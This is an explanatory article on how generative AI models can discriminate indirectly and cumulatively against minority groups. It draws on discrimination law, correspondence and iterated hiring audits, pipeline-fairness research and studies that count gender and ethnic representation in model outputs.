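# Indirect and cumulative discrimination by generative AI models against minority groups

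## Generative models, minority groups and the basic terms of discrimination

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images and other content on request. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, write text, and image generators such as Midjourney make pictures from written descriptions. Both can treat ethnic, religious, gender and other groups unequally. Sometimes a single output makes this obvious, as when a chatbot produces a slur. Indirect and cumulative discrimination are harder to see. A model may give every user an answer that looks reasonable and still leave one group worse off, because the disadvantage appears only across thousands of answers, arises when somebody acts on an answer, or builds up from small gaps over years.

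Researchers have not yet established how often, or how severely, current generative models discriminate against minority groups. They take most of their terms from discrimination law and their main method from labour economists, who were measuring bias in hiring long before computers were used to read résumés.

### How associations enter a model

Developers build an LLM in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Whenever a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and which words tend to appear together. If the text pairs "nurse" with "she" far more often than with "he", a model that predicts the text well will do the same, without anyone having to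 add that association. Image generators learn similar patterns from pictures and their captions.

In their research review *Addressing Bias in Generative AI*, Wei, Kumar and Zhang (2025) trace bias to training data, algorithms and human judgement. A model trained on data that mostly reflect certain groups or viewpoints will mostly reflect them too. Algorithms can add bias even when the data seem balanced, and they can give too much weight to patterns common in the majority.

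Training reduces the model's average error. A group that supplies 1% of the examples accounts for roughly 1% of that average, so a model can be quite wrong about the group with little effect on its overall score. Another distortion can arise when the model generates text. Suppose that after the words "the engineer said that", a model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30%. A program that always picks the most likely word will write "he" every time, so a 70/30 split in the data becomes 100/0 in the output. Chatbots usually pick with some randomness, which reduces the effect.

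A freshly pretrained model only continues the text it receives. Post-training teaches it to answer questions and decline some requests. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then have people or other models rate its attempts, and adjust it towards the answers that score well. Wei and colleagues note that human labelling can skew a model for or against particular groups. For example, if raters tend to find one dialect less professional than another, the model may learn that preference even if no one states it.

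Developers also use post-training to suppress slurs and stereotypes, so this stage can remove a bias or even reverse it. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen LLMs screen job candidates. The one model from 2023 favoured White-sounding names. None of the later models did so to a statistically significant degree, and several leaned the other way. The researchers suggest that post-training changed what the models had learned in pretraining. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because they compared finished models from different years, not the same model before and after post-training.

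### Minority groups, and the reach of a single model

In research on discrimination, "minority" usually refers to a group's standing rather than its size. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) uses the word for disadvantaged racial groups of any size and cites South Africa as a country where a group can be the numerical majority and still face discrimination.

The panel considered only racial groups, but the same reasoning applies to women. They make up about half the population, yet they have long held a weaker position in working life, and the text and pictures from which models learn reflect this. The law also treats sex as it treats ethnicity. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, while other US statutes protect disabled people and workers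 aged 40 or over. EU directives cover a similar list, including sexual orientation. A group defined by one of these traits is a protected group. A White applicant or a man can also be a victim of discrimination under these laws.

Generative models have a wider reach than older decision software. A bank's credit-scoring program affects people who want credit from that bank, whereas a single general-purpose LLM can draft a reference letter, summarise a patient's notes, advise on a salary and help a child with an essay. Wei and colleagues list operations, finance, marketing and human resources among the business functions in which LLMs play a growing part, and also discuss health care. Most organisations use a model that someone else trained, either by paying for access or by downloading it, and add their own instructions.

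A bias acquired in training can therefore affect all of these tasks, though it won't necessarily appear in every one. A model might assess résumés fairly but write biased stories. One person may encounter the same model at school, at the clinic and in a job application without knowing it. This makes two further ideas relevant, systemic discrimination (the part of a disparity in one decision that comes from discrimination in other decisions) and cumulative discrimination (discrimination whose effects carry over into later outcomes).

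### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under EU law, direct discrimination occurs when a person receives, or would receive, less favourable treatment than someone else in a comparable situation because of ethnicity, sex or another protected trait. US lawyers call this disparate treatment. In a 2019 case, for example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces Title VII, took action against an adult retail chain after staff at two of its shops allegedly told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs.

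Employers rarely admit a discriminatory motive, and US law does not require an admission. A court can infer the motive from the difference in treatment itself.

Indirect discrimination is the use of a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The US term is disparate impact. In 2019, the EEOC sued a trucking company that gave all job applicants the same physical ability test, alleging that the test disproportionately screened out women.

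The US doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court stopped a power company from requiring a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and neither had much to do with how well people did the job. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a claim today. First, the complainant has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the claim survives only if the complainant can identify an equally effective alternative that has a smaller impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

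EU law uses a similar test with fewer steps. A neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. So in both systems, a disparity raises the question of discrimination but doesn't settle it, because the rule may be justified. For example, a trucking company may well need workers who can lift things.

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way of catching practices that probably hide an intention to discriminate. Under this reading, an employer has to show little more than that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress wrote into the statute in 1991.

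A language model that marks down a résumé because the name at the top sounds Nigerian discriminates directly. A model that marks down every applicant with a gap in employment can discriminate indirectly, because this neutral rule will tend to disadvantage mothers more than other applicants. Tests that only swap the names on résumés could fail to detect this.

AI fairness researchers use another pair of terms, which classify harms by their effect on the victim rather than their cause. Allocative harm is the loss of a job, a loan, medical treatment or some other good. Representational harm lies in how a group is portrayed, stereotyped or left out. If an image generator draws every cleaner as a dark-skinned woman and every judge as a White man, the pictures demean some people and may shape what viewers expect of them, even though no one has lost a job as a result.

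Discrimination law and most of the social science behind it deal mainly with allocation. The National Research Council, for example, limited its definition of discrimination to behaviour and practices, excluding prejudiced attitudes and stereotypical beliefs. Generative models blur this distinction because producing a stereotype is itself behaviour, which a model may repeat millions of times.

### The correspondence audit

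Direct discrimination is hard to prove from ordinary data. If Black applicants receive fewer job offers than White ones, the employer can always say that the applicants differed in some way the researcher did not see. In a correspondence audit, researchers avoid this problem by writing fictitious résumés, putting names on them at random, sending them to real employers and counting the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, any systematic difference in replies must come from the names.

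The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending four résumés to each, two with White-sounding names and two with African-American-sounding names. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked with passers-by in Chicago that people associated them with the intended race. Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a 50% higher rate for White names. A White name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight more years of experience. Stronger credentials raised callbacks more for White names than for African-American names, so they did not close the gap.

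For 83% of the advertisements, no applicant heard back, and for another 5% the employer called equal numbers from each group. The entire result comes from the remaining 157 advertisements, where employers favoured the White names in 111 cases and the African-American names in 46. No applicant could have detected this pattern from their own rejections, and anyone who investigated a single employer would most likely have found no sign of it.

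Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. A job normally received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Across the nearly 42,000 applications with Black names, that gap amounts to between 850 and 900 fewer contacts. Later papers sometimes quote other estimates from this experiment, such as the 1.6 points given by Gao and colleagues.

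Repeated sampling of the same companies also let the three economists see where the gap came from. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts, and the statistical evidence was strong enough to single out 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. For men and women the average gap was almost exactly zero. That average hid real differences, since some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the two roughly cancelled out. An average of zero can therefore sit on top of a good deal of discrimination. (The "systemic" in the paper's title follows the EEOC, which uses the word for a widespread pattern or practice, for example across one company.)

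Researchers who use the method acknowledge its limits. Bertrand and Mullainathan pointed out that it measures callbacks, not job offers or wages, that some employers may not notice a name or infer race from it, and that many people find work through acquaintances rather than advertisements. A name might also signal social class, although callbacks in their data had little relation to the typical education of mothers who chose each name. Kline and colleagues add that an audit can miss bias that occurs only later in hiring.

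A correspondence audit can find direct discrimination, but it cannot detect indirect discrimination from a neutral rule, such as a diploma requirement like the one in *Griggs*. The two résumés differ only in the name, so a neutral rule treats them alike.

Replacing the employer with a language model takes little adaptation. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a job posting and one candidate profile, and accepted only "yes" or "no" as an answer. They ran 24,024 Black–White pairs through every model, more than a human recruiter could handle.

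### The impact ratio

Indirect discrimination requires a different measure, which compares outcomes for real groups of applicants with all their differences. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer invites 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants to interview, the impact ratio for women is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75.

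US agencies have long judged such figures by the four-fifths rule. They generally regard a selection rate "less than four-fifths" of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). At 0.75, the employer fails this test, but the result is not conclusive because the employer can still try to justify the practice.

The rule is crude, and a single decision can change its result when there are few applicants. If an employer with 20 applicants of each sex invites nine women (45%) and twelve men (60%), the ratio is 0.75, which fails. Inviting one more woman raises it to 0.83, which passes. The result also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Purely as arithmetic, the average callback rates from the two field experiments give a ratio of 6.45 ÷ 9.65 = 0.67 for Boston and Chicago, which fails, and 23.0 ÷ 25.1 = 0.92 for the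 108 large companies, which passes. Yet the second experiment leaves no serious doubt that employers treated applications with Black names worse. If the 3.2-point gap from Boston and Chicago had occurred where employers called back 60% of White applicants, the ratio would have been 0.95.

The rule's official standing is also uncertain. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978 and the Office of Legal Counsel has declared unconstitutional. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the federal agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the rescission would not bind the other agencies that use the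 guidelines. Anyone with two selection rates can still calculate the impact ratio, whatever the guidelines' legal status.

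## How small disadvantages add up

A correspondence audit and an impact ratio each describe a single decision, but the result of one decision is often used in the next. A teacher's grade goes into a university application, and a first job goes on a résumé. Discrimination in one decision can therefore affect a later one, even if the person making the later decision treats everyone alike.

In *Systemic Discrimination*, the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) study such chains under that name, while the National Research Council calls them cumulative discrimination. The terms largely describe the same chain, but researchers measure systemic discrimination by starting with a result, such as a gap in promotions, and working out how much of it comes from biased hiring, whereas they measure cumulative discrimination by starting with the biased hiring and following its victims for, say, twenty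 years. The terms do not match completely, because systemic discrimination can also come from a biased decision that people expect later. In an example from Bohren and colleagues, a defence lawyer who expects a biased jury may settle for a plea deal, so the jury's expected bias affects the outcome even though no trial takes place.

Both terms differ in meaning from indirect discrimination, which concerns a rule and whether its user can justify it. A strength test that excludes more women because women have less upper-body strength on average may discriminate indirectly, although no earlier discrimination produced the gap. By contrast, a hospital can easily justify hiring only trained surgeons, even if medical schools have turned away qualified members of a minority. The resulting disparity is systemic but probably lawful. *Griggs* involved both indirect and systemic discrimination, as Bohren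 and colleagues explained in an earlier version of their paper, since Black workers lacked the required diplomas partly because of discrimination in schools.

Discrimination can be repeated without being cumulative. At the difference in contact rates that Kline and colleagues found, 2.1 percentage points, someone with a distinctively Black name who sends out 100 applications loses about two contacts. That is a real harm, but the hundredth employer sees the same application as the first. The harm becomes cumulative when a missed job leaves a gap on the résumé that the next employer reads.

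The National Research Council observed in 2004 that legal standards treat discrimination as an event at a specific time and place, and give little weight to what happened earlier or in other areas of life. Some international bodies take a wider view. Philosophy News' *towards a conception of systemic discrimination* notes, for example, that the UN committee on discrimination against women can investigate grave or systematic violations of women's rights.

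### Three routes, and the role of feedback

The Council describes three ways discrimination can accumulate. The one that spans the longest period is across generations. Discrimination that lowers parents' earnings also limits which school districts they can afford, so their children may do worse at school even if nobody discriminates against the children themselves.

Discrimination can also accumulate across the stages of one domain, such as education or work. Most US schools sort pupils into classes by achievement, starting in elementary school, and each placement affects what a pupil learns before the next one. The Council cites research by Mickelson on Charlotte–Mecklenburg, a school district long considered a model of desegregation. Among eighth-graders whose second-grade scores were in the top tenth of their year, White pupils were about four times as likely as Black pupils to be in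 the highest English track. Differences in prior achievement and family background did not fully explain the gap.

Finally, disadvantage in one domain can lead to disadvantage in another. Where a family can find a home determines which schools and jobs are within reach. A prison sentence can interrupt a young person's schooling and make steady work harder to find for years afterwards.

In the simplest case, the total disadvantage is the sum of the separate effects. The Council also describes feedback, in which one discriminatory event makes another more likely. If teachers expect less of Black or Hispanic pupils, the pupils may perform worse, which seems to confirm the expectation. Workers who expect unfair treatment from employers may see little point in further training, and their lower skills then reinforce the employers' prejudice. Models can produce feedback too, for example when their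 output becomes training data for later models.

Small disadvantages add up faster when each one makes the next more likely. Suppose a worker has a 10% chance each year of receiving an unfairly bad review. Over 20 years, she can expect two. If every bad review also raises the chance of another by five percentage points in each later year, because new managers read the old reviews, she can expect about 3.3 over the same period. In the first two or three years, the two cases would be almost impossible to tell apart.

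*What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024) treats this kind of amplification as the defining feature of systemic discrimination. It also concludes that the same mechanism can amplify a remedy. In the example, an employer who prevents one unfair review in the first year also prevents some of the later ones.

### Splitting a gap into direct and systemic parts

Anyone who wants to measure systemic discrimination has to decide where the chain begins. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case about screening for bowel cancer. A nurse writes up each patient's medical history, and a doctor reads the file, talks to the patient and decides whether to recommend screening. Three economists study the same clinic:

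- One gives Black and White patients identical files to take to the doctor. The doctor recommends screening somewhat less often for the White patients.
- Another has Black and White patients tell the nurse identical histories. White patients now come out slightly ahead, because nurses use more serious language when they write up a White patient's history.
- The last compares patients who turn out to have the same cancer status. White patients are much more likely to get a recommendation, mainly because Black patients less often know whether a parent or grandparent had the disease.

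All three are right, but each holds something different equal between the groups. One holds the file equal, another the reported history, and the last the disease itself. Bohren and colleagues call whatever is held equal the reference qualification. Only discrimination that enters after this starting point counts in the result, so a figure for "total discrimination" means little unless the researcher also states the starting point.

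Once the starting point is fixed, the gap splits exactly into two parts. Call the groups 1 and 2, and compare only people with the same reference qualification. A₁ is the decision that a file leads to if it belongs to someone in group 1, and A₂ is the decision that the same file leads to if it belongs to someone in group 2. E₁ is the average over the files that people in group 1 actually have, and E₂ is the average over the files of group 2. Then:

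E₁(A₁) − E₂(A₂) = E₁(A₁ − A₂) + (E₁(A₂) − E₂(A₂))

total gap = direct part + systemic part

The direct part is what people in group 1 gain because the decision maker judges their files by group 1's rule instead of group 2's. The systemic part is the gap that would remain if the decision maker judged everyone by group 2's rule, which must come from differences in the files.

Take two equally qualified groups of job applicants. Referees write strong letters for 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. A screener advances 40% of applicants with strong letters and 20% of the others, and pays no attention to group. The shares that advance are:

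- Group 1: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32%
- Group 2: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

The screener treats identical files identically, so the direct part of the gap is zero and all two percentage points are systemic. A correspondence audit that sent the screener identical letters under different names would correctly find no discrimination by the screener, but it would miss the discrimination in the process as a whole.

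The ten-point gap in letters shrinks to two points at screening because a strong letter raises an applicant's chance of advancing by only 20 points, and 20% of ten is two. The gap would disappear if the screener ignored letters, and it would stay at ten points if the screener advanced every applicant with a strong letter and no one else. The effect of an early bias depends equally on its size and on how much weight later decision makers give to its result.

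If the screener also discriminates, the split between the direct and systemic parts depends on how the researcher calculates it. Suppose only 35% of strong letters in group 2 lead to the next round. Group 2's rate falls to 27.5%, and the total gap rises to 4.5 points. The formula above gives a direct part of 3 points and a systemic part of 1.5. An equally valid version, which uses group 2's files for the direct part and group 1's rule for the systemic part, gives 2.5 and 2. The results differ because a strong letter now helps group 2 less than group 1. Bohren and colleagues suggest averaging the two versions as another option.

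### The iterated audit

An ordinary audit finds only direct discrimination. To find the rest, a researcher also has to know how the outcome of one decision changes the next. Bohren and colleagues developed a method for this, the iterated audit, and tried it in two field experiments.

In the experiment on race, the researchers sent about 1,000 applications with distinctively Black or White names for entry-level sales jobs at five US chains that sell cars or car parts. They chose this sector because Kline and colleagues had found especially large racial gaps there. Half of the applicants had no work experience, and half had held one similar job.

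Among applicants without experience, employers called back 25.6% of those with White names and 13.2% of those with Black names. With experience, the rates were 31% and 27%, so experience shrank the racial gap from about 12 percentage points to 4. But applicants need a first job to get experience, and employers discriminated most against Black applicants who were looking for one.

How many applicants find work depends on how often callbacks lead to a job and how many jobs there are to apply for. The researchers surveyed 107 hiring managers in the industry, who estimated that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to an offer, compared with 71% for experienced ones. The researchers also counted local vacancies and found a median of eight.

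By a rough calculation, the gap between White and Black applicants in finding a first job is widest when the number of vacancies is moderate. If every application is an independent chance, inexperienced White applicants get offers from 14% of their applications (25.6% × 55%) and inexperienced Black applicants from 7%. With one vacancy, the gap is therefore seven percentage points. With eight, about 70% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants find a job, a gap of 25 points. With 40, nearly everyone does, and the gap falls to about five points. Bohren and colleagues likewise found that systemic discrimination mattered most in places with a moderate number of vacancies.

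At the median, total discrimination against applicants in the second round was nearly twice the direct part, so an audit of that round alone would have missed almost half of it. The researchers calculated this share for one sector, which they picked for its large gap, and relied on managers' estimates of how often callbacks turn into offers, since fictitious applicants can't take jobs.

The experiment on gender used reference letters. Their wording varies too much for a researcher to test every difference separately, so Bohren and colleagues tested whole letters. They had ChatGPT write letters for two men and two women, using the same qualifications and work history for each man–woman pair. They then recruited 296 hiring managers with experience in science and technology jobs. Each manager rated four candidates from three sets:

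- Set A had men's names and letters written for men.
- Set B had women's names and the letters written for men, with only the names and pronouns changed.
- Set C had women's names and letters written for women.

Managers rated how likely they were to recommend each candidate for the next stage and estimated an hourly wage. They had reason to answer honestly because the researchers used the ratings to find them real candidates with similar backgrounds. The table gives the gaps as a percentage of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary.

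| Comparison | What differs | Gap in hiring likelihood | Gap in wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Name only (direct) | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |
| B and C | Letter only (systemic) | 26.6% | 42.7% |
| A and C | Name and letter (total) | 28.6% | 31.4% |

Almost the whole gap came from the letters. For wages, the systemic part was even larger than the total gap, because managers who read the same letters offered women slightly more than men. A standard audit would have compared only sets A and B and found no significant discrimination. The researchers also counted how often the letters used language about ability, leadership and similar qualities, but these counts explained almost none of the gap.

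The experiment measured how strongly unequal letters influence a reader. It gives little evidence about how often current models write such letters, because the researchers produced them on purpose. They first checked that four sample letters had the gender differences known from earlier studies, then asked ChatGPT for more letters with similar sentiment and types of words.

### Stages that each pass the test

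A gap can also grow because applicants have to get through every stage of a process. If a company hires in five stages and each has an impact ratio of 0.94, every stage is well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but the process as a whole falls below it. A group's chance of getting the job is the product of its pass rates, so the overall impact ratio is the product of the five ratios, 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73. The cumulative ratio drops below 0.8 at the fourth stage.

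If each of five stages passes 50% of the favoured group and 47% of the other, then out of 10,000 applicants from each group, about 313 and 229 get the job. The ratio between the groups' success rates widens with each stage, but the gap in percentage points narrows from 3 at the first stage to 0.8 at the end, because so few people from either group remain. Whether the disadvantage has grown therefore depends on the measure.

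An impact ratio of 0.94 at each of five hiring stages produces an overall ratio of 0.73 only because a rejection at any stage ends the process. If the same people instead applied for five separate jobs, each with an impact ratio of 0.94, the ratio of total offers would still be 0.94.

In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) prove that ratios multiply in this way for qualified people, but only under a demanding condition. The early stages must measure fairness among people who are suited to the job, not just those who look suited to an interview. Suppose a skilled applicant has a poor résumé because no one taught her how to write one. An interview stage that treats equally good résumés equally is fair by its own standard but still rejects her. If this happens more often in one group, the whole process can be unfair even when each stage is fair by its own standard.

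Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, show that unfairness can grow arbitrarily large in just two stages. In one of their examples, a company hires people into teams and later promotes the best performer in each team. It gives similar candidates similar chances of being hired and judges performance fairly within each team. But it always places minority recruits alongside a more qualified majority colleague, perhaps to give them a mentor, so they rarely win promotion. An auditor who checks hiring and promotion separately will find nothing wrong with either. In ordinary repeated decisions, by contrast, small departures from fairness build up only gradually.

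Disadvantages also add up across a model and the people and procedures around it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that researchers have to analyse the whole system, because parts that are fair on their own may not be fair together.

### When gaps fade, cancel out or meet a correction

Disadvantages that carry over do not have to grow. The National Research Council cites research by Sacerdote, who found that the descendants of enslaved Americans caught up with the descendants of free Black Americans in literacy and occupation within two generations of the Civil War, closing a large gap. This does not show equality with White Americans, whom Sacerdote did not study. Borjas found that differences in education and skills between immigrant and native workers' families disappeared after about four generations, although the Council warns against applying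 this to every immigrant group.

A gap between groups fades if only part of it carries over from each stage to the next and nothing adds to it. If half carries over, for example, a ten-point gap falls to five points, then to 2.5. If each stage also adds two points of new discrimination, the gap settles at four points. It keeps growing only if all or nearly all of the earlier gap carries over, or if feedback adds to it.

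Selection can also keep disadvantages from adding up fully. Suppose a biased recruiter sets a higher bar for women. The women who clear it will tend to be stronger than the men, so a fair interviewer will pass a larger share of them. The interview stage then has an impact ratio above 1 for women, which partly offsets the earlier disadvantage. An auditor who saw only the interviews might conclude that the company favours women. Bohren and colleagues similarly note that, in studies where direct discrimination reverses over time, the group that evaluators end up favouring may still be worse off overall, given its original qualifications.

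Biases in opposite directions can cancel out. Bower and colleagues imagine 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, equally qualified on average, who compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. A company that treats them equally would hire 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants on average. If it favours minority applicants three to one for interviews and majority applicants three to one for jobs, those averages stay the same. Total discrimination is then zero, but some people have lost an interview and others have lost a job because of their group.

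An average can hide differences among members of the same group. In an online experiment, Bohren and colleagues had recruiters choose between workers after seeing their scores on a task, and the recruiters favoured men by 28 points. Hiring managers then saw a worker's score only if a recruiter had chosen that worker. This hurt women with high scores, because managers often had no proof of their ability. These women faced a gap of 24 points, of which 15 came from direct discrimination and 9 from systemic discrimination. The missing information, if anything, helped women with low scores. The estimated systemic part was 4 points in their favour, but this was not statistically significant. Their total gap was close to zero, even though managers still discriminated against them directly.

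Later decision makers could in principle correct an earlier bias. A manager who knows that referees undersell women can read letters about women more generously. In the bowel-cancer example, the doctor makes a similar correction for Black patients, but it is too small.

Experiments suggest that such corrections are often weak. *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit*, a trial-registry entry by Imas (2023), describes an iterated audit with a different design, which the same economists ran before their study of car dealers and car-parts shops. They showed 208 hiring managers four résumés each. Some of the Black applicants had the work experience typical of White applicants, while others had less, in line with the discrimination measured in an earlier field study. Bohren and colleagues report that they told the managers about that study and explained why the applicants' experience differed.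 The managers still rated the Black applicants with less experience lower, and this accounted for most of a total gap of about 20% of a standard deviation.

In a laboratory experiment, researchers assigned workers to groups at random, biased the performance scores by group and told all participants exactly how they had done it. Participants who saw the biased scores corrected for some of the bias when they predicted a worker's performance. The next participants, who saw only those predictions, made no statistically significant correction. They seem to have assumed that the previous person had already corrected for the bias.

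Later stages can't correct some earlier damage. Bower and colleagues note that if an interview round lets through only one or two minority applicants, the company can hire at most those one or two. Missing information causes a similar problem, because a manager who knows little about a group's members can treat them more generously on average but still can't tell which of them are the strongest.

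LLMs that work together can also pass bias on to one another. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) studied teams of LLM agents that assess patients, with one agent combining the others' findings into a decision. Corrections at this last step changed the racial gap in triage (the ranking of patients by urgency) by at most about 0.02, and sometimes made it slightly worse. Hiding every mention of race from the last agent didn't remove the gap, because the other agents had already built it into their urgency levels, test orders and admission recommendations.

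*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a team of agents can also amplify a single agent's bias. The researchers deliberately introduced gender bias through prompts and found that the final decisions changed in ways the agents' separate behaviour did not explain. Adding a machine-learning system to arbitrate helped, within limits. Because the bias was artificial, the results show how bias can spread but not how much exists in systems that companies use.

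### What research has added since 2004

The National Research Council called its own chapter "necessarily quite speculative". Very few researchers had tried to estimate cumulative effects, and the Council found a lack of studies that both credibly measured discrimination and traced its consequences over time. One study it cites found that wage gaps between Black and White college graduates were small when they were first hired and grew in later years. Accumulated discrimination would produce this pattern, but the Council acknowledged that other causes could too.

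*Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* combines the 12 available field experiments that continued to the job offer stage. Employers in these experiments showed further racial discrimination after the callback, where most audits stop.

Bohren and colleagues summarise studies by other researchers that split discrimination into direct and systemic parts in new areas. Zivin and Singer attributed 75% of a racial disparity in how pollution affects home values to systemic discrimination. Gawai and Foltz put the systemic share at two-thirds for pay gaps between foreign-born and US-born academics. Baron and colleagues found that biased decisions by the child protection staff who screen reports accounted for a substantial part of the discrimination in foster-care placements. Lodermeier, however, concluded that racial disparities in evictions were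 probably direct. No standard systemic share carries over from one field to another, let alone to generative models.

*Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) estimates that Black workers in its data earned $3,740 a year less in total, of which $2,230 was direct. The remaining $1,500 or so, about 40%, is the systemic part, which the paper links to unequal access to education and jobs. Such estimates are less reliable than those from an experiment because differences that the data do not record can end up in the direct part, and differences in education or work history may have causes other than discrimination.

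In an undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice*, Laufer (2019) found signs in Philadelphia court records that imprisonment makes later convictions more likely, even after allowing for known risk factors. Courts that use past convictions to predict future crime may therefore be partly measuring the effects of their own earlier sentences. If those sentences were biased, the predictions will carry the bias forward.

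The two field experiments by Bohren and colleagues provide the clearest causal evidence, but each covers only two decisions and uses fictitious applicants. Following real people through a longer process requires records that organisations often don't keep. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, divides the agency's hiring process into seven stages. The researchers could calculate how often the agency shortlisted men and women each year from 2017 to 2022. They had no data on which shortlisted candidates employers hired, so they could not calculate an impact ratio for the whole process.

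## Stereotypes and omissions that show only across many outputs

Discrimination can accumulate through a chain of decisions about individuals. A generative model can also disadvantage a group through output that isn't about any real person, such as stories, pictures and invented customer profiles.

*Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) divides discriminatory output into two categories. The first, demeaning and abusive content, includes insults and hate speech and can occur in a single output. In 2023, for instance, a German civil rights group found that the language model Luminous completed "Muslims are" with a phrase calling them the enemies of humanity. The second, inadequate representation, is a skewed pattern in who appears and in what role, which exists only across a set of outputs. If a model mostly mentions men when writing about well-paid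 jobs and women when writing about badly paid ones, each sentence may be unobjectionable on its own.

Hacker and colleagues list stereotyping under demeaning content, but a stereotype can also arise from how often a model repeats a portrayal. A model that makes its Jewish characters bankers far more often than its other characters reproduces an old prejudice, even if no single story about a Jewish banker is an insult.

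### Counting who appears

If an image generator draws a man in 70% of its pictures of doctors, a user who asks for one picture and gets a man learns almost nothing about this skew, because a generator that drew men and women equally often would draw a man half the time. Seven men in ten pictures is still weak evidence, since the balanced generator would draw at least seven about 17% of the time. But it would draw at least 70 men in only about one in 25,000 sets of 100 pictures.

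Researchers therefore send a model the same open request many times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. They record who appears in each output and in what role, usually with the help of another program, and compare each group's share with a baseline. For *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), one of the largest of these counts, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked four LLMs to invent profiles of US workers in 41 occupations. They collected at least 1,000 profiles per occupation from each model, more than 1.5 million in all. The prompt asked for a name, gender, ethnicity, salary and short biography but didn't specify any of them.

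*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes an audit of 27 image generators using a full prompt that names an ethnicity or nationality, a sex and a job. The researchers left one of these terms out of some prompts to see what each generator would fill in by default.

### What models fill in when nobody specifies an identity

In the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, most occupations were entirely or almost entirely one gender, while real occupations are far more mixed. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, 99% of those from GPT-4 and 89% of those from Gemini 2.5.

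The models sometimes went against gender stereotypes. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of these, women were the majority in a job held mostly by men. Women are 23% of US chefs, for example, but made up between 59% and 100% of the chefs that the four models invented.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found a similar surplus of women in fiction. They asked ten LLMs from 2024 and early 2025 to write the opening of a story about a character with a given job, 75 times for each of 106 jobs. Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 jobs, and men in only five.

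Yet when the researchers ranked the jobs from most female to most male, the order still followed stereotypes. They compared it with official US labour statistics and with ratings from a 2003 study of people's views on how male or female each job is. For all ten models, the ranking matched the ratings more closely than the statistics, by a modest 0.03 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means an identical order.

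Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training produced the surplus of women, because GPT-2 XL, a much older model with no post-training, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL differs from newer models in many other ways. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) makes a better comparison by following one model, OLMo 3, through its training. OLMo 3's developer publishes a copy from each stage, and four of these copies wrote 9,600 short life stories about workers in 15 jobs, from prompts that didn't specify gender.

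Each stage of post-training raised the odds that the character was a woman. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. The pretrained model needed a differently worded prompt, which may explain some of the first increase, but the prompt was the same after all three stages. The researchers searched the examples used in the first stage and found only 7.7% more female than male words, too few to explain the change.

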